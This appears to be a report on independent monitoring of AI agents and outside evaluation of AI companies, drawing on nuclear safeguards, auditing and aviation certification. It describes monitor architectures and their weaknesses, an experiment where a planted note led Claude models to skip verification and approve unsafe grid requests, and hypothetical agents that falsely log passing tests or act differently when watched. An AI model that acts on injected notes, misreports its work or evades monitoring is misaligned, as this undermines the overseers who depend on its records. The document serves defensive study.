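The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Some plants have no space for a second set of detectors, or have radiation that makes one hard to install and maintain, so inspectors share instruments with the plant operator. The agency must still reach its own conclusions, and its standard safeguards agreement with states requires its verification to include independent measurements and observations.

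The agency's first protection is authentication. The instrument cryptographically signs the data close to the sensor, so inspectors can detect a change made further along the cable or in the operator's computer. The second protection is the seal, which inspectors fix to cabinets, cameras and junction boxes. A seal shows that someone has opened the enclosure but does not prevent them from doing so. The agency records the unique pattern of marks inside each traditional metal seal before use and checks it when the seal comes back, so a substitute is easy to recognise.

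Inspectors also control the data. The agency holds the keys, keeps its own copy of the readings, and tests the instrument on material whose content it already knows. The operator may receive the same readings but does not supply the agency's copy.

These measures provide independence of control, since the operator cannot interfere without leaving a trace, but not independence of failure. If a detector breaks, both sides lose the reading and the inspectors may have to measure the material again, which is still much better than accepting a false reading. An AI company that can't afford a second recording system could copy the arrangement by signing entries where they are created, giving the keys to someone outside the product team, and planting known events to check that they are recorded correctly.

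### A separate observation channel

Lu's design applies these ideas to the evaluation of AI systems. Evaluators sometimes switch off selected safeguards to see what an agent would do without them, so they need other protection that stays on. In the design, the agents work inside a sandbox, and a second boundary surrounds it. The monitor, the evidence store and the automatic controls are between the two, where the agents cannot modify them.

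Records of actions, tool calls and network activity reach the monitor through a one-way channel. The monitor never queries the agent, changes its inputs or rewards, or writes to storage that the agent can read. It reports to human evaluators by a separate route, and the evidence store keeps the records. Neither the agents under test nor the agents that help with the evaluation, for example by preparing tasks, can access the monitor or its records.

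The one-way channel makes tampering harder and stops the agent from seeing how the monitor reacts. An agent that sees those reactions may learn that it is being watched and behave differently. Lu accepts that the agent may work this out anyway, so the other controls have to work even if it does.

A monitor that never communicates with the agent cannot correct it, so separate controls must stop the agent according to rules set in advance. Under Lu's rules, activity must stop if it could affect real systems or people, if it exceeds the agreed limits of the test, or if the evaluators can no longer monitor it adequately. The last rule is the AI counterpart of Criterion 23. Many of these controls can be simple, because checking a narrow safety condition is often easier than doing the agent's task. For example, a network rule can block internet access regardless of what the agent is trying to do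 online.

Lu presents an architecture but reports no measurements of how well it works. The architecture is designed mainly to guard against the agents. An operator that owns both the sandbox and the evidence store could still rewrite the evidence, and a one-way channel does not prevent false data from being sent through it.

### Checks that agree because they read the same data

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) reports an experiment on false data in a simulated local electricity network with 26 solar installations. An AI agent or other program requests that some installations export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. A request is unsafe if it would leave the voltage anywhere in the network above 105% of its nominal value. A safety gate checks each request before it takes effect.

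The ordinary gate estimates the present voltages from the same readings and records that the agent uses, adds the rise it expects, and compares the result with the limit. It also runs standard statistical tests for inconsistent readings. With unaltered data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones. Xia then simulated an attacker who controlled the readings from the solar installations and knew how the gate worked. The gate approved 95% of unsafe requests, although the largest change to any reported voltage was typically about half a percent. The network had few other measurements to check the solar readings against, so the false readings shifted the estimate.

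Checking the same evidence more strictly helped little. When the gate requested fresh readings from the solar installations and checked them against the estimate, it still approved 94% of unsafe requests, because the attacker supplied the same false values again. A 1% safety margin reduced this to 22%, but the gate then rejected every safe request in the experiment.

Xia's alternative gate reads four customer electricity meters, whose data arrive by a channel the attacker does not control. At each meter it requires that

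independent reading + predicted rise ≤ limit

It can also carry out a small part of the request first and check whether the voltage responds as predicted. This gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under the same attack.

How the gate used the meters mattered as much as whether it had them. Suppose the true voltage is 104.0%, the attacker has lowered the estimate to 103.4%, and the request would add 1.4 points. The ordinary gate calculates 104.8% and approves the request, but the voltage would really reach 105.4%. If a meter is typically off by 0.3 points, the 0.6-point gap between its reading and the estimate could be chance, so it isn't strong evidence that the estimate is wrong. If the gate instead adds the 1.4 points to the meter reading, it gets about 105.4% and refuses. In the experiment, a gate that used the meters only to test the estimate approved 58% of unsafe requests. Xia also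 tried combining the meter readings with the other data used to make the estimate. When both gates were tuned to refuse safe requests equally often, the gate using this combined estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests, while the gate that added the rise directly to the meter reading approved 8%.

The new gate had a hidden dependency on the solar readings, which it still used to predict the rise. As a result, 87% of unsafe requests got through it when Xia let the attacker design attacks for each gate. The figure fell to 20% after Xia changed the gate to start from the operator's own settings. When records assigned a solar installation to the wrong one of the network's three phases, the error distorted both the model of the network and the interpretation of the meters. The new gate then approved 12% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the ordinary gate.

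Xia also put three Claude models in the agent's place and gave them access to the meters. They usually checked the meters without being told to, and under attack they never approved an unsafe request in full. When Xia added a note to the data stating that verification was not required, two of the models approved a total of three unsafe requests. The gate, which worked outside the agents, prevented every violation that the note would have caused.

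The percentages come from one simulated network in which every request was deliberately set close to the limit and the attacker chose from a limited set of attacks, so they can't be used to predict how often an AI monitor will be fooled. But the same failure can occur wherever a checker relies on the agent's evidence, as it does at the coding-agent company. If the agent writes in its log that all tests passed, a monitor that reads the log will accept that result. Rerunning the tests on a clean machine would give the monitor something like Xia's independent meter.

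### Signatures, witnesses and attestation

If a log is kept in a plain file, anyone with write access can later change an accurate entry without leaving a trace. Three techniques protect against different kinds of tampering, and the second and third each address a weakness left by the one before.

A *signature* on a log entry exposes changes by anyone who lacks the secret key used to make it. The logging program calculates the signature from the key and the entry's text, and a reader can check it with a matching public key. If the agent edits the entry, the check fails. To expose deletions as well, the program calculates a digest of each entry, a short code that changes whenever the text changes. It then combines the digests into a single code for the whole log, called the root, which changes if an entry is removed. But whoever holds the secret key, usually the operator, can alter an entry,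 sign it again and calculate a new root.

An *outside witness* exposes changes by the holder of the key. The operator regularly sends the current root to another organisation, which keeps it. If the operator later changes earlier entries, its new root will not be consistent with the one the witness holds. For the same reason, the operator can't show one history to an auditor and another to a regulator without risking detection. The witness needs only the root, not the company's code. An entry is protected only once the operator has sent a root that covers it, so an operator that sends one every hour has up to an hour to make changes. The witness also can't stop the operator from writing a false entry in the first place.

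*Hardware attestation* lets an auditor detect log entries written by the wrong program. A protected part of the processor computes a digest of the program it loads and signs the digest with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The program's own signing key never leaves the protected area. The auditor can therefore check that the approved logging program was running and that it wrote the entries, then check the entries' signatures and the witnessed roots. If the operator had substituted its own program to invent or drop entries, the first check would fail.

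Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that none of this reveals whether the attestation hardware itself has been compromised. Attestation also doesn't ensure that the input is true, because the approved program signs whatever it receives. Attested logs would therefore not have protected Xia's ordinary gate.

A record can also be genuine but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a company that checks published web content and had made 4,734 observations of 3,413 public addresses. Its instrument stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes, so the company had to exclude 82 addresses whose content it might have read only in part. The digest of a page cut off in this way is correct and can be signed, witnessed and attested, but it is evidence only about the first part of the page.

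Their remedy is to attach a statement of scope to every record that a conclusion depends on. It specifies whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what was left out and why. Suppose the coding-agent company has perfect, witnessed logs of 940 agent sessions. An auditor could verify every entry and still not know that the agent had run 1,000 sessions, 60 of them on a server with no recorder. The total has to come from a source outside the log, such as the bill for computing time.

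### What separation costs

Nuclear regulators do not require full separation at every reactor. In its guidance for research reactors and similar facilities, the NRC assumes that most can pose an acceptably small risk without separating the protection system from other subsystems, though high-power test reactors may need to separate them. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed letting applicants justify departures from the General Design Criteria within a licence application rather than request a separate exemption. The NRC argues that this would reduce cost and uncertainty while keeping plants adequately safe. Its chairman expected the commission to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

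Separate monitoring of AI uses computing power, storage and reviewers' time, as Lu acknowledges, and it can delay legitimate work. Xia's gate refused 22% of safe requests, and its meter readings take minutes to arrive. Increasing the number of independent meters from one to sixteen cut the share of unsafe requests approved under attack from 19% to 0.2%, but raised the share of safe requests refused from 11% to 37%, because each meter adds its own errors. Xia suggests using the gate only for requests that come near the limit, since it almost never refuses others. The coding-agent company could likewise rerun tests only for changes that affect customer data or live servers. An emergency stop should not wait for these checks, and Lu would verify it afterwards.

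Separation also creates new targets for attack. A second copy of the logs gives attackers another place to steal source code, customer data and any passwords that appear in commands. Anyone who takes over the stopping mechanism can halt the product, and if agents stop whenever the monitor fails, an attacker can halt them by cutting a cable. That is tolerable for a coding agent, which loses some hours of work, but may not be for an agent that helps to run a hospital. A one-way channel still delivers the agent's own text to the monitor, and that text may mislead a monitor built on a language model, as the note misled Xia's agents. Active checks also carry a risk. In 7 of the 1,027 episodes in which Xia's agents tried out part of a request, the trial pushed the voltage over the limit.

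The cheapest measures are among the most useful for the coding-agent company. Moving the log out of the agent's reach, giving the monitor its own passwords and sending a root to an outside witness every few minutes would cost far less than a second computing cluster. These measures would also deal with deliberate interference, which a second cluster with the same administrators would do little to stop.

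### Tests for the coding-agent company

An assessor can begin by listing everything the monitor needs in order to observe, decide and intervene, along with who can change each item and who would notice its loss. The company's engineers will probably leave something out, such as the service that translates machine names into addresses or the account that pays for storage. The assessor can then cut each dependency and see what happens.

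The assessor should cut the monitoring channels one at a time, because a test of the whole system can succeed even if one of its backups failed months ago. Criterion 21 requires that operators be able to test a reactor's protection channels independently while the reactor is running, to find failures and lost redundancy. The assessor should use harmless tasks and agree the limits of the test with one senior person, without warning the staff who are supposed to respond.

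| Dependency | What the assessor does | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Data path | Stops the recorder during a test session | The session halts, or an alarm reports the gap |
| Host and power | Shuts down the monitor's machine | The agent pauses, or another monitor takes over |
| Network | Blocks the monitor's connection | Entries wait in a queue and an alarm reports the delay |
| Credentials | Tries the agent's passwords on the monitor's machine | The machine refuses them and records the attempt |
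| Update channel | Submits a harmless change to the monitor from the agent's account | The change waits for approval from outside the product team |
| Log storage | Tries to alter an old test entry and to add a harmless line in another user's name | The store refuses both, or a check against the witness exposes them |
| Means of stopping | Stops a test agent that has a background task running | The task ends too, and a separate check confirms it |

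When the result is a changed file, the assessor should compare digests as well as sizes. In the web-checking example, 294 of the 298 pages that changed between observations kept the same length.

The company as described so far would probably fail most of these tests, because nothing in its setup stops the agent or alerts anyone when the monitor fails.

A monitor outage that nobody notices can undo years of improvement in the monitor's miss rate. In the earlier example, 10 of the old agent's 100 harmful changes a month got past the monitor. If the monitor were down unnoticed for three days of a 30-day month, all 10 harmful changes made in those days would get through, along with 9 of the other 90. The total would almost double, to 19. The usual precaution is for the monitor to send a regular signal to someone outside the product team, who investigates when the signal stops.

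A signal of this kind shows only that the monitor is running. To test the whole route, the assessor can plant harmless events that should raise an alarm and count how many reach a person. If the assessor places 300 events at random and all of them arrive, the assessor can be 95% confident that the route loses fewer than 1% of such events. This is good evidence against accidental gaps, but weaker evidence against deliberate evasion, because an agent looking for a place where nothing is recorded would not choose at random.

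## Organisational separation

In the coding-agent company, the staff who run the monitor report to the head of product, and moving the log or resetting the passwords would not change that. A reviewer with a complete and accurate record of what the agent did can still decide that a suspicious session isn't worth an argument with her manager. Her decision depends on who hired her, who can dismiss her and who will hear if she raises an alarm.

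### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, distinguishes three ways in which engineers who check critical software can be independent of the people who write it.

*Technical independence* means that the checkers had no part in developing the system and form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution. They should also use their own tools. If they have to share a tool with the developers, such as an expensive simulator, they should test it for faults that could hide errors in the system.

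*Managerial independence* means the checkers belong to an organisation separate from both the developers and the programme's managers. They choose what to examine, how and when. They report to both groups at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first.

*Financial independence* means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so they can't end an awkward investigation by moving the money elsewhere.

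Technical independence makes independence of failure more likely but doesn't ensure it. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately and still made the same mistakes. Managerial and financial independence protect the checkers against interference. Even together, the three don't ensure independence of interest. For example, a checking team with a budget from head office meets the financial requirement even if its members own shares that will rise when the product ships.

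NASA founded a programme of this kind in West Virginia in 1993, following recommendations made after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The programme checks the software of the agency's most critical missions. Most of its money comes from NASA's central safety budget, so the checkers are independent of the missions but not of NASA.

NASA did not apply the principle everywhere. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its seven astronauts, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme itself paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to constrain it. The board recommended that the headquarters safety office have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

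IEEE 1012 also grades arrangements by how much independence they provide. In the weakest grade, called embedded, the developer's own staff do the checking alongside the development team. AI companies use the same word for outsiders who work inside the company, so the label alone does not show how independent someone is.

An assessor can turn these definitions into questions for the coding-agent company:

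- Who selects the monitor's staff, and who can dismiss them?
- Who pays them and decides on their promotion?
- Who tells them what to examine and where to set the alarm threshold?
- Who can overrule a finding?
- Who can keep a finding from the people who would act on it?

The answer to every question is probably the head of product. Suppressing a finding does more damage than overruling it, because it leaves others nothing to judge. A manager who overrules an alarm in writing takes responsibility for the decision, and others can later judge whether it was reasonable.

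The company could change most of the answers cheaply. The monitor's staff could report to a committee of the board, which alone could dismiss them, and their budget could be fixed two years ahead. They would still work for a company that profits from the agent, so they would be about as independent as NASA's checkers.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required many of its more polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a private firm, which sent its readings to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee.

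Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Over two years, they worked with the regulator and 473 plants, and randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new rules. They chose the auditors for these plants at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if these checks showed their readings were accurate.

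Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

When the researchers measured emissions themselves at the end of the experiment, they found that plants under the new rules also emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, mainly because of reductions by the worst polluters. This matters because a better report is of little use if nobody changes anything in response.

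Many auditors worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm that reported truthfully on plants in the new system kept reporting falsely on plants that had hired it, so honest firms replacing dishonest ones can't explain the difference.

The experiment can't show which change made auditors more honest, because random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements all began together for the same plants. Auditors might have become honest because plants could no longer dismiss them, because the fixed fee covered the cost of a proper visit, or because somebody might measure the same chimney again. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, so results before and after it can be compared, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. An AI company that copied only the central payment would have no evidence that this alone works.

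Checking more often may achieve less than changing who does the checking. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same economists, found that doubling the rate of government inspections in Gujarat raised compliance only slightly. They thought this was because the regulator was already sending inspectors to the worst offenders.

A company that chooses its own checker can distort the result even if nobody lies or takes a bribe. Suppose ten outside firms offer to review the coding agent's sessions, and out of every 100 harmful sessions the strictest firm would flag 95, the most lenient 70 and the average firm 85. A company that picks a firm at random would miss 15 on average, while one that picks the firm with the fewest complaints would miss 30.

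Repeat checks would be the easiest part for an AI company to copy. An outsider could draw 50 sessions at random each month and give them to a second reader who doesn't know the first verdict. But whether a code change was harmful can be a matter of judgement, unlike the concentration of smoke from a chimney, which can be measured. The two readers may also make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine AI judges did.

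### Inspectors on Boeing's payroll

The United States has long relied on manufacturers' employees to help certify aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises them to approve designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers itself, and they reported to FAA specialists. In 2009, Boeing adopted a system under which the company selected and managed them.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated and published its final report in September 2020.

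According to the committee, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the engineers who represented the FAA at Boeing knew this, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

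Having the government, rather than Boeing, employ every inspector would have left two problems unsolved. First, FAA officials depended on Boeing for their information, much as Xia's safety gate depended on the solar readings. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The officials they deceived were government employees with no stake in Boeing. Second, the committee described FAA managers who overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour.

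In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The manufacturers' engineers often know the aircraft best, and the system had operated for decades while flying became very safe. Congress kept the system in the reform it passed in December 2020, but gave the FAA a say over each representative and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

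An employee who monitors an AI agent for its developer has the same conflict of interest as Boeing's representatives, but less protection. The representatives could also report to a regulator with legal power over the product, whereas a reviewer at the coding-agent company who feels pressured can only go to the manager applying the pressure.

### The evaluators' conditions

AI companies began to admit more outside evaluators in 2026, and the evaluators tried to agree on terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions. It is an open letter to developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, dated 18 September and with more than 100 signatories.

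The condition on independence excludes evaluators that an AI company owns or governs, that do other significant business with it, or that accept rewards that depend on their findings. Evaluators must also keep full editorial control and disclose possible conflicts of interest. Another condition is that companies admit several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

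The letter's condition on transparency calls for publication of methods, findings and the terms of access, and for unfiltered communication with the company's board. The company may remove information only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, and only through a process with a time limit. The condition on retaliation covers lawsuits and funding, because an evaluator that expects to lose its income after an unflattering report will be tempted to soften it. The letter also calls for evaluators to have access equivalent to that of senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

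These conditions would close several of the gaps at Boeing. An evaluator who can talk to engineers in private has a chance of hearing about a bad simulator test. But the exception for intellectual property is wide, because much of the evidence about a model's dangers is also information about how the company built it.

The letter lets the company choose its evaluator. It includes nothing like the random assignment or the central fund in Gujarat, although admitting several organisations would provide some of the benefit of repeat checks. Many of the signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit if companies accepted the terms. This may help explain why the terms place more obligations on the companies than on the evaluators, though it doesn't make the terms wrong.

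The letter cites AEF-1, a more detailed standard, as an example of how to codify such terms, and reports that some evaluators have begun to use it. AEF-1 requires that the company did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts. Its checklist shows readers how an evaluator answered each question.

### Former colleagues, job offers and donors

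Joe Bak-Coleman argues that these rules create an appearance of independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he looks for conflicts of interest that an evaluator could have without breaking AEF-1.

The checklist includes a question about whether any of the evaluation staff currently work for the company or a direct competitor. An evaluator can answer no even if they left the company last month, just finished consulting for it, or are considering a job offer from it. Scientific journals commonly ask about recent interests as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before submission.

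In one case Bak-Coleman gives, a member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with the company about a job, and the checklist still recorded that nobody worked for both. His source is METR's disclosures page, so METR appears to have revealed the talks without the checklist requiring it. That is to METR's credit, but a standard should not rely on evaluators volunteering more than it requires. Adding two questions, about employment in the past four years and about current job talks, would fix this with almost no extra work.

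His objection about dependence on future access is harder to answer with a disclosure form, because every evaluator who works by invitation has the same reason to be gentle. A fixed term would help more. If a company had to admit an evaluator for three years and could end the arrangement only for a breach of security, a harsh report in the first year would not put the evaluator's access at risk until the third.

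Bak-Coleman's other main objection is about funding. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he describes wealthy donors who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which finance organisations that evaluate those companies. He also describes staff moving among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how readers would react if investors in oil companies financed the bodies that inspected those companies. He adds that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

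METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no single company could easily leave it short of money. But AI companies have also given it access to models and tokens (prepaid use of those models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that withdrew them would make METR's other work harder.

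Bak-Coleman expects some to reply that certain donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and that former employees of AI companies may have sold their shares. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that independence depends partly on public perception. METR's own policy uses a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict of interest would trust the assessment materially less.

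A better reply would point to what the evaluators have published, such as Rein and Kaufman's criticism of OpenAI's monitoring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and expected the company to change the public version. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to do this. Yet readers can't tell from published criticism what an evaluator left out, and Gujarat's auditors also reported some violations. A second team with the same access could check for omissions by comparing its results with the first team's.

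A financial tie can also make an evaluator too harsh. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule out the arrangement for that reason alone. The announcements give no sign that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, a damaging report on OpenAI could benefit a part-owner of the assessor, and readers would have reason to doubt the assessor's criticism as well as its praise.

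### How Anthropic and OpenAI admit outsiders

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October 2026, the month after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies. By then, several companies had also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers.

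| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge this publicly | None named |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Anthropic has given six METR employees hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

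Rein and Kaufman had less freedom to discuss redactions at OpenAI. According to CNA, Reuters had also reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic became more open as they went on.

SecureBio's position in tier 1 is much weaker. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider rights after the review. Anthropic may intend this as a normal way to build trust, but it also means that Anthropic will make that decision after reading what SecureBio wrote about it. Bak-Coleman objects to this kind of dependence on future access, which is unusually direct in SecureBio's case.

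Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to have suitable expertise and to be independent of it, for example by holding no Anthropic shares and receiving no Anthropic funding. Consulting firms normally charge for their work, and Accenture also has a large business relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. The Forum's condition on other significant business would seem to exclude such a firm. Faculty may still be good at finding faults, and it can be sensible for a company to buy that service. Its reports should be treated as expert advice to Anthropic and given less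 weight as independent evidence for the public.

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) that it uses outside assessments to help validate safety claims, protect against blind spots and make risks more transparent. An assessor can protect against blind spots without publishing anything, but the other two aims require that someone outside OpenAI learn the result and have reason to believe it.

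Anthropic has compared its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is. A bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't send them home, and its regulator can order it to change. Anthropic invited METR's researchers, and they can't order it to do anything. Nuclear regulators in the United States also limit how long a resident inspector may stay at one plant, so that friendships with the staff don't affect the inspector's judgement.

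### The redacted report of November 2026

METR's report of 5 November 2026 is an example of deep access with limited publication. Its researchers studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) dates the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times the earlier rate or as high as 3 times.

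*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of the evidence, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR submitted a report of around 100 pages to Anthropic. In a few cases, Anthropic had withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". METR could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether any finding depended heavily on it. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not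 discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. This ambiguity makes the redactions more serious, because another expert might reach a different conclusion from the same figures, but no expert outside METR and Anthropic can examine them. Readers could more easily have accepted a competent team's summary if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction. Infobae reports that METR acknowledged the report does not achieve transparency about the evidence.

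The project's terms were broader than those for embedded evaluators. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the project began well before the embedding programme and was separate from it. Anthropic might not have been able to remove as much under the narrower October categories. The first embedded report on a sensitive subject will be a better test of the evaluators' terms.

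Even the redacted work gave the public information it could not otherwise have had. Anthropic had stated in its August risk report that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. METR had access to the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below a factor of two, and that Anthropic considered a factor above two plausible there. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

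Both versions were defensible, but a reader of the public one would have been more confident that the company was below the line. METR published its own view on the same day as the assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider without access could not have made that criticism, and one who needed permission to publish might not have been able to share it.

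### The companies' reasons for secrecy

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, adding to the risks METR worries about.

The argument is stronger for evidence that describes a method than for evidence that describes only a result. If one training technique explains half of the acceleration, naming it could well spread its use. A rival learns little it can use from a graph of how fast the scores of unreleased models have risen, although it may learn how hard it has to compete. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a financial interest in what the report revealed, and it alone decided what to remove. An outsider would need the redacted text to tell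 whether a redaction was made for safety or business reasons.

METR has sometimes been in that position. In March 2026 it read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). Such an assessment gives readers an outside opinion on whether the redactions were reasonable, which is useful, though less so than seeing the text. This arrangement works only if the evaluator can state its opinion publicly.

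Secrecy about the monitor itself is easier to defend, because a full account of how agents could avoid OpenAI's monitoring would help anyone who wanted to avoid it, including future models that learn from published text. This reason for secrecy weakens once the company has fixed the flaw and somebody has verified the fix, so such redactions should have an end date.

Outside access also creates a security risk. Every evaluator who can read a company's secrets is another person a thief can deceive or bribe, and the evaluator's employer may have weaker defences than the company. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes nobody obtained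 sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

These incidents support careful limits on how evaluators work, but they are a poor reason to keep evaluators out. Six people using Anthropic's laptops in Anthropic's offices add little to the risk already posed by the company's many employees, and the secrets don't ever have to reach METR's computers.

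However, a company that owns the evaluators' laptops may be able to see what they are looking for. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as companies do, and that without it people can't fully trust either their independence or their results. A company that learns which 200 test cases an evaluator will use can fix only those. The evaluators could draft their tests on their own machines and bring them in only when they run them.

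NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, says that pressure on companies to open their internal evaluations to outsiders may make those evaluations less rigorous, because staff who expect outside readers may write less frankly. But it also says that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than others would, and concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough.

A company can reasonably insist that its evaluators have expertise and can be trusted with its secrets, and few organisations meet both requirements. But CNA reports that experts regard the companies' power to choose their evaluators as a threat to independence. To address both concerns, the company could reject candidates that fail a security check, and an outside body could then pick the evaluator at random from those that pass, much as the researchers in Gujarat picked the auditors. Random selection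 would achieve little with only two or three qualified organisations, so this approach depends on more of them being established.

### Independence without access or publication

A simple calculation shows how much a reader should learn from a favourable report under different arrangements. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the monitoring at the coding-agent company has a serious flaw. An outside reviewer with full access would find and report such a flaw 80% of the time and never reports one that doesn't exist. If the report is favourable, the remaining chance of a flaw is

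(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

The table repeats this for weaker arrangements. In one, the company commissions three such reviews, which miss flaws independently of one another, and publishes only the most favourable. In another, an independent reviewer sees so little that it finds one flaw in five. The last row uses figures from Gujarat, where auditors reported particulate violations at 7% of plants when 59% had them, which is about 12% of the true number.

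| Review | Serious flaws reported | Chance of a flaw after a favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 20% |
| Independent, full access | 80% | 5% |
| Most favourable of three such reviews | 51% | 11% |
| Independent, little access | 20% | 17% |
| Full access, as unreliable as Gujarat's auditors | 12% | 18% |

All the figures except the 12% are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. An honest reviewer who can see very little and a compromised one who can see everything are about equally useful, and neither is much better than no review. An operator therefore can't make up for poor access by pointing to the reviewer's integrity.

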